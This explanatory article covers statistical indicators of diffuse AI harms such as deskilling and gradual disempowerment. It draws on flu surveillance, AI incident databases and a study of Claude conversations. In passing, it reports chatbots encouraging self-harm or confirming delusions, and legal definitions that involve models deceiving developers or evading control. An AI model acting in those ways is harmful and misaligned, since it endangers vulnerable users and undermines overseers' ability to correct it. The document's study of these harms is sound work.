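# Population-level indicators of AI harms that no single incident reveals

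## Why some AI harms leave no incident, and how disease surveillance finds such harms

Population-level indicators of AI harm are statistics about large groups of people, measured at regular intervals, that may show damage no individual case would show. They include the employment of young workers in jobs that AI can do, the performance of students or doctors once the AI is switched off, and the share of decisions that firms hand to software. Researchers, companies and governments have begun to collect such figures, partly with methods that public health agencies have long used to track disease. The figures complement incident reporting, in which developers, users or journalists record incidents, meaning single identifiable events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

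If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to go to bed and he dies in the night, the case has a date, a victim, a transcript and a product, and a relative, doctor or lawyer has good reason to report it. But if a whole country's radiologists work for ten years with software that marks suspicious spots on scans, and end up finding fewer such spots on their own, none of them could say when the change happened. Their loss of skill harms no patients as long as the software works. When it fails, the hospital's records will show a missed tumour that looks like the ones radiologists missed before the software existed.

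A diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people, or over so long a time, that it shows only in aggregate figures. One example is deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do a task unaided. A shortage of entry-level jobs would be another, as would a slow decline in the supply of reliable knowledge.

### What incident rules leave out

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the law's central term, "catastrophic risk", as a foreseeable risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must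 also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury; loss of control that leads to death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The reporting form must include the date of the incident, but the radiologists' lost skill has no date. Even an enormous loss of wages would fit poorly under "property".

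The legislature wrote the law for catastrophes, and such a law needs a clear boundary, so these limits are deliberate. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly aggregate summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but that summary can include only events that already met the definition.

Company rules have a similar shape. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires before releasing a model. It reserves its closest attention for capabilities whose risks meet five criteria:

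- **Plausible:** someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the model's capabilities closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
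- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Because the last criterion contains an "or", a slow harm can still qualify if nobody can undo it. A profession that had lost both a skill and the people able to teach it might be such a case. The framework's definition of severity doesn't mention a single incident either. The obstacle for diffuse harms is the measurability requirement, because it refers to tests of the model. Such tests can show how well a model reads scans, but not whether radiologists can still read them.

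Persuasion is an example. In its announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. That document repeats the "single incident" wording and lists harmful manipulation as a risk. It calls OpenAI's approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than tests before release. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

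In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up a checklist of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and applied it to ten cases. The checklist handled sudden, severe events well but had more trouble with the case of Grok, an AI system with an image generator. Thousands of unconnected users had used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, which is too low to escalate. The case qualified for escalation only because the checklist has a step that groups incidents with a common cause. EU rules for banks and other financial firms require computer failures to be grouped in this way, but SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

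Grouping works when a harm consists of many small events, but in the radiologists' case there are no events to group. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for continuing, low-level harms across large populations that have no clear beginning or end. Their example is the gradual erosion of reliable information. Such a condition exists in every country at once, so an alert designed for cross-border events would either always be active or never be triggered. They propose borrowing a method from banking, where firms compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when losses rise beyond a set tolerance. The signal would then be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm. For AI, this would require agreed categories of harm and continuous measurement, but developers, who hold most of the data, currently publish only occasional snapshots.

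Ten cases judged by the checklist's designers cannot show how often real regulators would miss something, but the gap in the legal texts does not depend on those judgments.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Most diffuse harms look survivable individually, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that together they could lead to a permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing power.

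They argue that these large systems serve people's interests tolerably well for two reasons. One is that people act deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed near 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. This dependence gives leaders a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content, whatever else those leaders may want.

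If AI systems become cheaper and better than people at their work, firms and states depend less on people. Income no longer goes mainly to workers, who then have less money to influence what is produced through what they buy. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need of its citizens' consent, much as governments with large oil revenues can often ignore their populations. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that keeps humans in charge of every decision loses business to one that does not, and countries face the same pressure from each other.

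Kulveit and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that people would notice the process and stop it. They reply that firms that profit from replacing people will also have the money to influence politics and public opinion, so people's ability to stop the process weakens as it continues. The second objection is that government, markets and culture keep each other in check. They reply that a remedy in one can shift the burden to another. For instance, if the state supports everyone who has lost income to AI, citizens come to depend on the state when it no longer depends on them.

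The argument is a chain of conditional steps, and the paper does not measure how far any step has gone. The argument depends heavily on how much of people's influence comes from their labour. Pensioners do no paid work but have a great deal of political power, which suggests that votes and laws can give people influence without it. But pensioners live in countries that still need most of their other citizens to work, so their example does not settle what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed. Economists and political scientists can reasonably disagree about this, and there is no historical precedent.

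Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of control shrinks. In the relative case, output would rise quickly and public services might improve, so a government that tracked only growth and living standards would judge the outcome a success.

They therefore call for new metrics. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of national output (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed content that people created, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are. Their political metrics include the complexity of legislation, as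 a rough measure of whether citizens can still understand it, and AI's role in courts and policymaking. They also want early warnings of feedback between these areas, for example through AI's part in lobbying.

Most of these indicators measure adoption, so they rise when more people use AI, whether or not anyone is worse off. AI's share of output would grow if people lost control of the economy, but it would also grow if they kept control and bought many useful machines. Kulveit and colleagues list among the open research questions how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They also note that researchers often lack an outside reference point for judging whether a social system still serves people. Public health has faced a version of this problem for decades, and influenza is the best-documented example.

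### How influenza surveillance works

Few people with flu take a laboratory test, so nobody can count the cases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, relies on a sample instead. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* explains that about 4,000 clinics and other outpatient providers across the country report every week how many patients came with an influenza-like illness and how many came for any reason. Epidemiologists call these providers sentinel sites because a limited number of them are used to monitor the whole population. An influenza-like illness is defined as a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or a sore throat. CDC divides the number of visits for such illness by the number of all visits and weights the states by population to get a national percentage. In the 2024–25 season the system covered more than 124 million visits.

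A percentage means little until someone knows what is normal. CDC's baseline, the level it expects visits to stay below when flu is not circulating widely, comes from a simple formula:

baseline = mean share of visits in non-influenza weeks + 2 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the weekly figures scatter around their mean. In an invented example, if the share of visits averaged 2.5% in quiet weeks with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the baseline would be 3.1%, two standard deviations above the mean. The actual national baseline for 2025–26, which CDC derived from the three preceding seasons, was also 3.1%. Regional baselines ran from 2.0% in four Midwestern states to 4.5% in the region around New York and New Jersey, and CDC warns against judging a region by the national figure.

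A threshold of two standard deviations is a compromise between missing an outbreak and raising false alarms, which are crossings of the threshold when the harm is absent. If quiet weeks were independent and followed a bell curve, about one in 44 would cross the threshold by chance. At one standard deviation, about one in six would, and people would soon stop paying attention to the alarms. At three, about one in 740 would, but the warning of a real epidemic would come later. Real weeks are not independent, because a wave of colds lasts longer than a week, so false alarms would tend to cluster.

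Many viruses cause fever and a cough, so a crossing does not prove that flu has arrived, and CDC says that the clinic figures need to be read alongside other data. After a crossing, epidemiologists therefore check reports from about 300 clinical and 100 public-health laboratories on how many samples contain influenza and of what type. They also check hospital admissions and emergency-department diagnoses.

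The winter of 2025–26 is the clearest example of this sequence. In the week ending December 6, 2025, the share of visits rose from 2.9% to 3.2%, a tenth of a point above the baseline, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu admissions hit 3rd-highest early season level in 15 years* (2025). Three weeks later it was 8.2%, the highest figure for that week in six years according to RT Magazine (2026), a trade publication for respiratory therapists.

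A rise in illness does not always appear first in clinic visits. In mid-October 2026, influenza-like illness accounted for only 2.1% of clinic visits, well under the previous season's baseline. But Rivers (2026), in the infectious disease newsletter *Outbreak Outlook*, pointed out that the share of laboratory tests positive for flu had doubled in three weeks, and that emergency visits for flu were running about six weeks ahead of the year before.

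An early signal also gives little evidence of how severe an outbreak will become. By late November, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) estimated at least 4.6 million illnesses and 3,400 deaths that season, but still classified its severity as low and cautioned that an early start does not necessarily mean a higher peak. Laboratories had by then identified nearly all the subtyped influenza A viruses as one strain, H1N1. Surveillance relied on different data to determine when the wave began, what was causing it and how much harm it would do.

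People who monitor AI can borrow the fixed definition, the count of all visits as a denominator and the habit of comparing several series. A baseline is harder to set. Flu goes away every summer, so CDC can calculate its baseline from quiet weeks, which it defines as runs of two or more weeks that each contributed less than 2% of the season's positive laboratory samples. AI use has no off-season, and no laboratory test can show that AI caused a particular radiologist's decline. Researchers can instead use the years before chatbots became common, or compare people who use AI heavily with people who hardly use it. Neither comparison rules out other causes, such as a pandemic or a change in interest rates.

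### Sentinel events and sentinel indicators

Medicine uses the word "sentinel" in a second sense, closer to incident reporting. In 1976 the physician David Rutstein and colleagues published a list of "sentinel health events". *Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)* (Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues, 1984, a reprint of a 1983 article) defines such an event as a preventable disease, disability or untimely death that serves as a warning that medical care may need to improve. Its example is a case of polio, which means that vaccination has broken down somewhere. One case is enough to justify a search for causes. In the 1930s, doctors in New York City investigated every death of a mother in childbirth in this way, and such deaths then fell rapidly.

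The 1983 article extended the idea to workplace diseases and listed 50 of them. By 1991 the list had grown to 64, according to *Occupational Sentinel Health Events SHE(O)*, a page from NIOSH, the US government's institute for occupational safety. Some of these diseases almost never occur without exposure, meaning contact with a suspected cause. An example is coal workers' pneumoconiosis, a lung disease caused by coal dust. Others, such as lung cancer, have several causes. Smoking accounts for most lung cancer cases and asbestos at work for some, so a doctor cannot interpret a single case without knowing the patient's work history.

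As with lung cancer, a single case of deskilling or job loss does not prove what caused it. A graduate may be unable to find work because of AI, a recession or a poor choice of degree. Evidence has to come from comparing groups with more and less exposure, which for AI means how much people use it or are affected by its use. The occupational-health researchers lacked the records for such comparisons because only 12 of the 50 states routinely coded the occupation or industry written on death certificates. Labour statistics that do not record whether a firm uses AI also lack the exposure data needed for these comparisons.

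Rutstein and colleagues also discussed latency, the delay between exposure and disease. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, can appear so late that the workplace responsible has changed completely, and finding the case then protects nobody there. Likewise, if AI weakens the training of junior staff, the damage may not show until they are senior, when both the software and the training will be different. This delay is the reason to look for sentinel indicators, which are regularly measured figures that should change early if a wider harm is developing. For a profession, one such indicator might be how well trainees perform without AI, rather than the error rate of the whole workforce.

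### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

CDC's figures appear a week or two after the visits they describe. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which was meant to close this gap with search data. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg et al., 2009) describes how Google's engineers compared the frequency of each of 50 million common searches with CDC's past clinic figures and kept the 45 that together matched best. The resulting estimates lagged by about a day, and at first they tracked the clinic figures closely.

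Google Flu Trends' estimates later became badly inaccurate. In the 2012–13 season, they put the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness at more than double what CDC's clinics recorded. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. CDC figures that were already three weeks old predicted the current level of flu better than Google's estimates did. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

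The underlying problem was that the service tracked searches, which can change for reasons other than illness. With 50 million candidates and only a few years of flu data, some searches were bound to match the flu curve by accident, or because they also peaked in winter. Engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball by hand, for example. Google also kept changing its search engine. It began to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, and Lazer and colleagues suspect that both changes increased flu searches without any increase in flu. Alarming news reports may also have led healthy people to search for flu.

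Data from AI products have the same weakness. If a company redesigns its chatbot so that people confide in it more, conversations about distress will increase even if distress does not. The Google error was found because the clinics had kept reporting in the old way. If health officials had replaced the clinic reports with Google's faster and cheaper estimates, nobody would have had anything to check the estimates against, and they could have stayed at twice the true level for years. Most proposed indicators of AI harm do not yet have independent data to check them against.

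### What a rising count of reports can mean

Incident reports have a further problem, which appears even when every report is accurate. The number of reports in a year is the product of three quantities:

reports = users × harms per user × share of harms reported

This is an identity, true by definition, and a count of reports reveals only the product. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
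|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Harms per million users | 20 | 10 | × ½ |
| Total harms | 200 | 400 | × 2 |
| Share of harms reported | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Reports | 10 | 40 | × 4 |

A newspaper could write that reports of harm had quadrupled, and the developer could reply that its product had become twice as safe for the average user. Both statements would be true, but neither would show that the number of people harmed had doubled.

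Whether the rate of harm or the total matters more depends on the decision. People deciding whether to use a product need the risk per user, as do engineers checking whether the latest safeguards worked. A health service needs the total, because the number of injured patients determines how many beds it must provide. A government needs both, since it could miss a growing burden if it watched only the rate, and might penalise a developer for making a safer product that more people used if it watched only the total. For flu, CDC publishes both the share of visits and estimates of total illnesses, hospital stays and deaths.

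The average rate can mislead as well. Suppose the original 10 million users still suffer 20 harms per million, while the 30 million newcomers use the product only occasionally and suffer about 6.7 per million. Each group then accounts for 200 harms. The total is 400 and the average is 10 per million, as in the table, but the product is no safer for the original users. To detect this, an analyst would need harms broken down by how heavily people use the product, which public incident reports rarely include.

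The number of users is the easiest of the three factors to obtain, since companies count their customers and sometimes publish the totals. The share of harms that people report is the hardest. It can jump after a lawsuit, a new law or a well-publicised death, and fall when the public gets used to a problem. Estimates of this share from statistical models of incident data rely on assumptions that are often hard to check.

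For many diffuse harms, the share reported is practically zero. A radiologist who has lost some skill does not know it and files nothing, so the count stays at zero whether the loss affects a hundred radiologists or all of them. Better reporting forms would not reveal the loss. Detecting it requires testing a sample of radiologists at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, just as the clinics in CDC's network count their feverish patients every week, even when there is no flu.

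## Reading AI incident databases as epidemic data

When people do report harms, the reports collect in public databases, which researchers have begun to read the way epidemiologists read case reports from clinics. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database, a collection of alleged harms and near misses involving AI. Contributors send in material, mostly news articles, and editors sort it into incidents. By 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Just 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

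With so few contributors, the count depends on where they look. In a roundup covering February to April, an editor at the AI Incident Database (2026) described searching Balkan news sources for incidents the project had missed. Such searches improve the database, but they also raise the count without any rise in harm. Public attention to AI can inflate the count too, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems.

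### Six phases instead of a count

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes using incident data to classify each type of harm into one of six phases, rather than to measure its exact risk. Health agencies did the same for COVID-19 when case counts were unreliable. The phases use "endemic" as epidemiologists do, to mean persisting at a steady level.

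| Phase | Meaning | Rule applied to each month |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incident on record, perhaps because nobody detected one | Count is zero |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate | Low and rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the system | Rising |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate stays high | High, not rising |
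| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls keep them fewer and milder | Middling, not rising |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild | Low, not rising |

A regulator might only keep watch on a rare harm, but investigate one in rapid expansion and require companies to report it.

Before applying the rules, Abraham and colleagues try to remove three distortions from the incident counts. The first is the delay before incidents reach the database. If only half of a month's incidents usually arrive within two months, an analyst can double the count for a month that ended two months ago. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), the researchers corrected the latest four months this way, multiplying the newest month's count by up to five.

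The researchers correct for growth in use by dividing the number of incidents by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. They correct for publicity by estimating how many incidents to expect given the level of Google searches for the topic, then subtracting that estimate from the reported number. Google searches were a poor measure of flu partly because they tracked public attention, which is what the researchers want to measure here. But a real wave of deepfake fraud would also lead more people to search for "deepfake", so this correction can remove some of the real increase in harm along with the effect of publicity.

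Each month then gets a standardised score:

score = (month's figure − average month) ÷ standard deviation

For vehicles, "low" means more than 0.3 standard deviations below the average, "high" means at least 0.3 above it, and the slope over three months shows whether the figure is rising. The rules don't include severity or controls, so a month can be labeled "mitigated" even if nobody took any action to reduce harm.

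Abraham and colleagues also tried a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assumes a system moves between unobserved states and infers the current state from the data. It failed on the vehicle data because the monthly count took only five values, from zero to four, and the model in effect fitted a separate state to each.

### The test on self-driving cars

California offers a rare chance to check the method. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their mileage every year, so these figures do not depend on press coverage.

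The AI Incident Database held 75 vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57% of the months had none. Abraham and colleagues compared the database with the DMV's collision reports over 85 months. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV had as many as 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12), and shifting one by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20.

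They then applied the phase rules to each series separately. The two phases agreed in 15.3% of months, or 13 of the 85. Some agreement would occur by luck, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts it. Chance agreement is the share of months that would match if someone shuffled each series at random, and here it was 9.7%:

kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

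A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By this measure, the phases from the news-based database contained almost no information about those in the official record.

The comparison was somewhat harsh. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that never occurred in the DMV series. At most 39 months could have matched, so kappa could not have exceeded about 0.40. The database also included crashes outside California and crashes involving Tesla cars with a human driver in charge, neither of which the state's testing programme covers. Still, only a third of the 39 months that could have matched did.

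Incident counts based on news reports can rise even as collisions fall, which could mislead a regulator who relies on them. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its robotaxi service after one of its cars struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her 20 feet. The California DMV's count of Cruise collisions then fell from six to eight a month to nearly zero. But vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over the following months, because the suspension was big news.

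The labels are also sensitive to the choice of threshold. The series averages about 0.6 incidents a month, and a month with one incident is just under half a standard deviation above that average. When the researchers moved the upper threshold across that point, 26 months switched between "mitigated" and "unmitigated".

### What expert reading recovered

Abraham and colleagues had more success when they read the reports themselves. They excluded the Tesla cases and those outside California. They assumed that no company would make its cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents would depend mainly on how much the cars drove. From the reports, they identified three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo, Google's self-driving project, in February 2016; Cruise's arrival as a competitor, marked by a crash in June 2022; and Cruise's departure after October 2023.

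Cruise's arrival and departure roughly mark the start and end of the period of greatest risk in the DMV data. Statistical analysis of the database had missed both boundaries. The match is loose, since the nearest breaks in the DMV series came in December 2021 and August 2023. The researchers also did the reading themselves when they already had the official data, so an independent panel might have done worse.

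Their assumption also rules out in advance the case that a safety regulator most needs to catch, a software update that makes the cars less safe. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was.

### The deepfake case

No agency counts deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues had no official record to compare with the 296 deepfake incidents in the database from March 2017 to September 2025. They also had no measure of use equivalent to miles driven, so they substituted stars from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and star projects they like. They added up the stars on eight deepfake tools and halved the weight of each star every two years to allow for ageing software.

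After these adjustments, an algorithm that looks for lasting shifts in a series found one in March 2022. The adjusted figure averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean for the next 43 months and did not return to its earlier level. The shift came about a year before the raw count surged in 2023, but the algorithm found it using data up to 2025, and nobody has shown that it would have raised an alarm in 2022. The date is also uncertain, because a robustness check put the shift in September 2021 with the same two-year halving and in February 2022 with faster ageing.

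The general finding that deepfake incidents moved from rare to persistent held up under many settings, but the phase labels did not. Under the six-phase rules, the period after March 2022 counted as endemic and mitigated. Abraham and colleagues called it unmitigated because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the problem. When they divided the series more finely, the last eight months came out as "rare and mitigated", although they averaged 13.2 incidents a month, the most in the record. The number of stars, used as the denominator, had grown so much that the adjusted rate looked normal. The researchers leave open whether the risk had fallen or the denominator had just grown faster than the incidents.

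They also compared the adjusted figure before and after 22 laws, policies and other events. The figure dropped substantially after a TikTok policy of August 2020, while the EU's AI Act had no detectable effect when it came into force. They conclude that rules work when they reach a company that can enforce them, as in 2018, when Uber stopped its self-driving tests within days of a fatal crash. This is plausible, but the TikTok result is weak evidence for it, because the comparison covered three months on either side of the policy, when the database was gaining only about one deepfake incident every three or four months.

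Even so, public demand for such judgments is strong. Atherton (2026) declared in *AI Incident Roundup*, a February post on the database's blog, that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later The Guardian reported the claim under a headline that attributed it to a study. Abraham and colleagues want expert panels to make such declarations, with the statistics as one of several inputs.

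### Estimating harm and exposure separately

The companion framework by Mengesha and colleagues, which shares three authors with the phase paper, relies less on incident databases. An analyst starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods, preferring official counts, then combinations of partial sources, then expert judgment. If experts cannot narrow a figure to within a factor of 100, the analyst declines to answer.

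Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the two trends together determine the classification:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

In the main example, Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compared 2024 with 2025 by how many of these conversations involved a chatbot encouraging the thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them.

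1. **Minimum harm.** The AI Incident Database contained two matching cases for 2024. For 2025 it had 12 matching entries, representing somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Two entries about broad patterns of chatbot behaviour, rather than single events, accounted for nearly all of that jump.
2. **Exposure.** The researchers estimated that weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
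3. **Harm.** From OpenAI's tests of its own models, they inferred that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That made 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.
4. **Comparison.** Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7. The share of these conversations that went badly therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, which makes the trend "mitigating".
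5. **Uncertainty.** The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and ran a simulation with random errors of that size. It gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating".

The label "mitigating" here describes a year in which the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues warn that readers should never interpret the label without the totals.

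The result also depends on less evidence than the five steps suggest. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure returns that share. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore comes from one company's tests of its own models, which the researchers extended to every other chatbot. The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although both estimates use the same user numbers. The incident database had almost no influence because it supplied only a minimum of two cases, compared with an estimate of 2.4 million.

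Official data make the method much more reliable. Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage grew faster, from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. In the simulation, "mitigating" had a weight of 91%.

Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trend for three other harms: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. Criminals do not report their failed attempts, so nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. The researchers' caution is a reason to doubt that GitHub stars can be used to estimate exposure to deepfakes.

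### Experts' corrections as an early signal

Incident databases record failures after they have caused or nearly caused harm. *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes looking earlier, at cases where a professional rejects an AI system's advice. Each time a doctor, lawyer or loan officer consulted the system, software would record eight items: the task, the AI's conclusion, its justification, the level of risk, how well the advice fits the institution's policy, how well it fits the evidence, whether the expert overrode it, and what the expert did instead. A second AI model would rate the risk and the two kinds of fit.

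If loan officers kept overturning the system's advice on applicants who had once been bankrupt, the bank would learn of a weakness in the system before many loans had gone wrong. The decisions they made instead would also show what the officers preferred.

So far Tempest-Walters has tested only the measuring instrument, an AI model that rates treatment plans. The model rated plans that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists wrote for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. When it rated the same plans twice, it gave the same answer 84% of the time on policy and 81% on evidence. It rated the specialists' plans highest on policy but GPT-4's highest on evidence, partly because the specialists justified their choices briefly and drew on knowledge outside the guideline. The test did not include any overrides by doctors or link the ratings to patients' health.

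Tempest-Walters notes that experts may override advice because it has a low rating, and that they check high-stakes cases more closely. Override rates are therefore a poor test of whether the ratings are right. They are an even worse measure of deskilling. Doctors who had lost the ability to spot the system's mistakes would correct it less often, and the falling override rate would look like an improvement in the AI.

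### Harms that never enter the database

These methods are most useful for harms that produce distinct events, especially where the law requires companies to report both the events and how much their products are used. Regulators can then tell whether a product is becoming more dangerous or just more widely used. News-based databases can still supply examples, reveal new kinds of failure and provide a minimum estimate of the harm.

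Mengesha and colleagues list six filters between a harm and a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it. The report must then reach the database, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of all cases passed each filter, one in 64 would be included. Analysts could still follow the trend as long as that share stayed constant, because it cancels out when they divide one year's count by another's. If the share is zero, as it nearly is for a radiologist's unnoticed loss of skill, both counts are zero and their ratio is undefined. Correcting for delay, exposure or publicity does not help, because each correction only rescales the count, which leaves a zero unchanged.

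*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies a method from the economist Charles Manski that puts limits on the true trend in harm without guessing what the unreported cases look like. The limits move further apart as the share of unreported harm grows, and if nearly all harm goes unreported, they allow both a steep rise and a steep fall.

Adding incidents to a database does not reveal the harms it misses if they are all of the kind that makes news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children from three public databases. It warns that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot "rarely produce a discrete reportable event", so even a collection this large probably undercounts them. For harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies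 that run the systems.

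## Chat logs as a measure of lost judgment and distress

Companies that run chatbots can look for harm in the conversations, without waiting for anyone to report it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of lost judgment, searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, for signs that users were letting it do their thinking for them. The conversations were a random sample of consumer use from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. Anthropic uses the same kind of logs to build indices of how much work people hand to AI, but this study concerned personal beliefs, values and decisions.

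### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that they believe false things about it, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic needs above the nature they care about. The person might also be short of time and submit a public comment drafted by the chatbot that misrepresents their view.

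A transcript seldom shows what people truly value or what they do next, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. They rated each conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates below come from the summary Anthropic published with the study.

| Potential for | Mild example | Severe example | Severe rate |
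|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot lets a wrong statistic pass | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | The user occasionally asks its opinion on values | The user trusts only its moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

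Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

The study also tracked four "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the chatbot appeared in 1 in 1,200, and severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500. Severe authority projection, which means treating the chatbot as an authority over oneself, appeared in about 1 in 3,900. Some users addressed Claude as "Master". Disempowerment potential generally became more common as each factor became more severe.

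Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment excludes most deskilling, so the rates do not measure lost skills. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS, for example, does not count as disempowered.

### How a classifier labels conversations that nobody reads

There are too many chats for people to read. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that OpenAI's tiny team for reviewing disturbing ChatGPT messages cannot keep up. Anthropic's researchers instead used language models to read chats, through a tool called Clio that hides the text from the researchers.

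1. **Screening.** A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations in which the question hardly arises, such as requests for help with code. It passed 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.
2. **Rating.** A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, followed written instructions to rate each remaining conversation on seven scales, one for each kind of potential and each amplifying factor. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's output.
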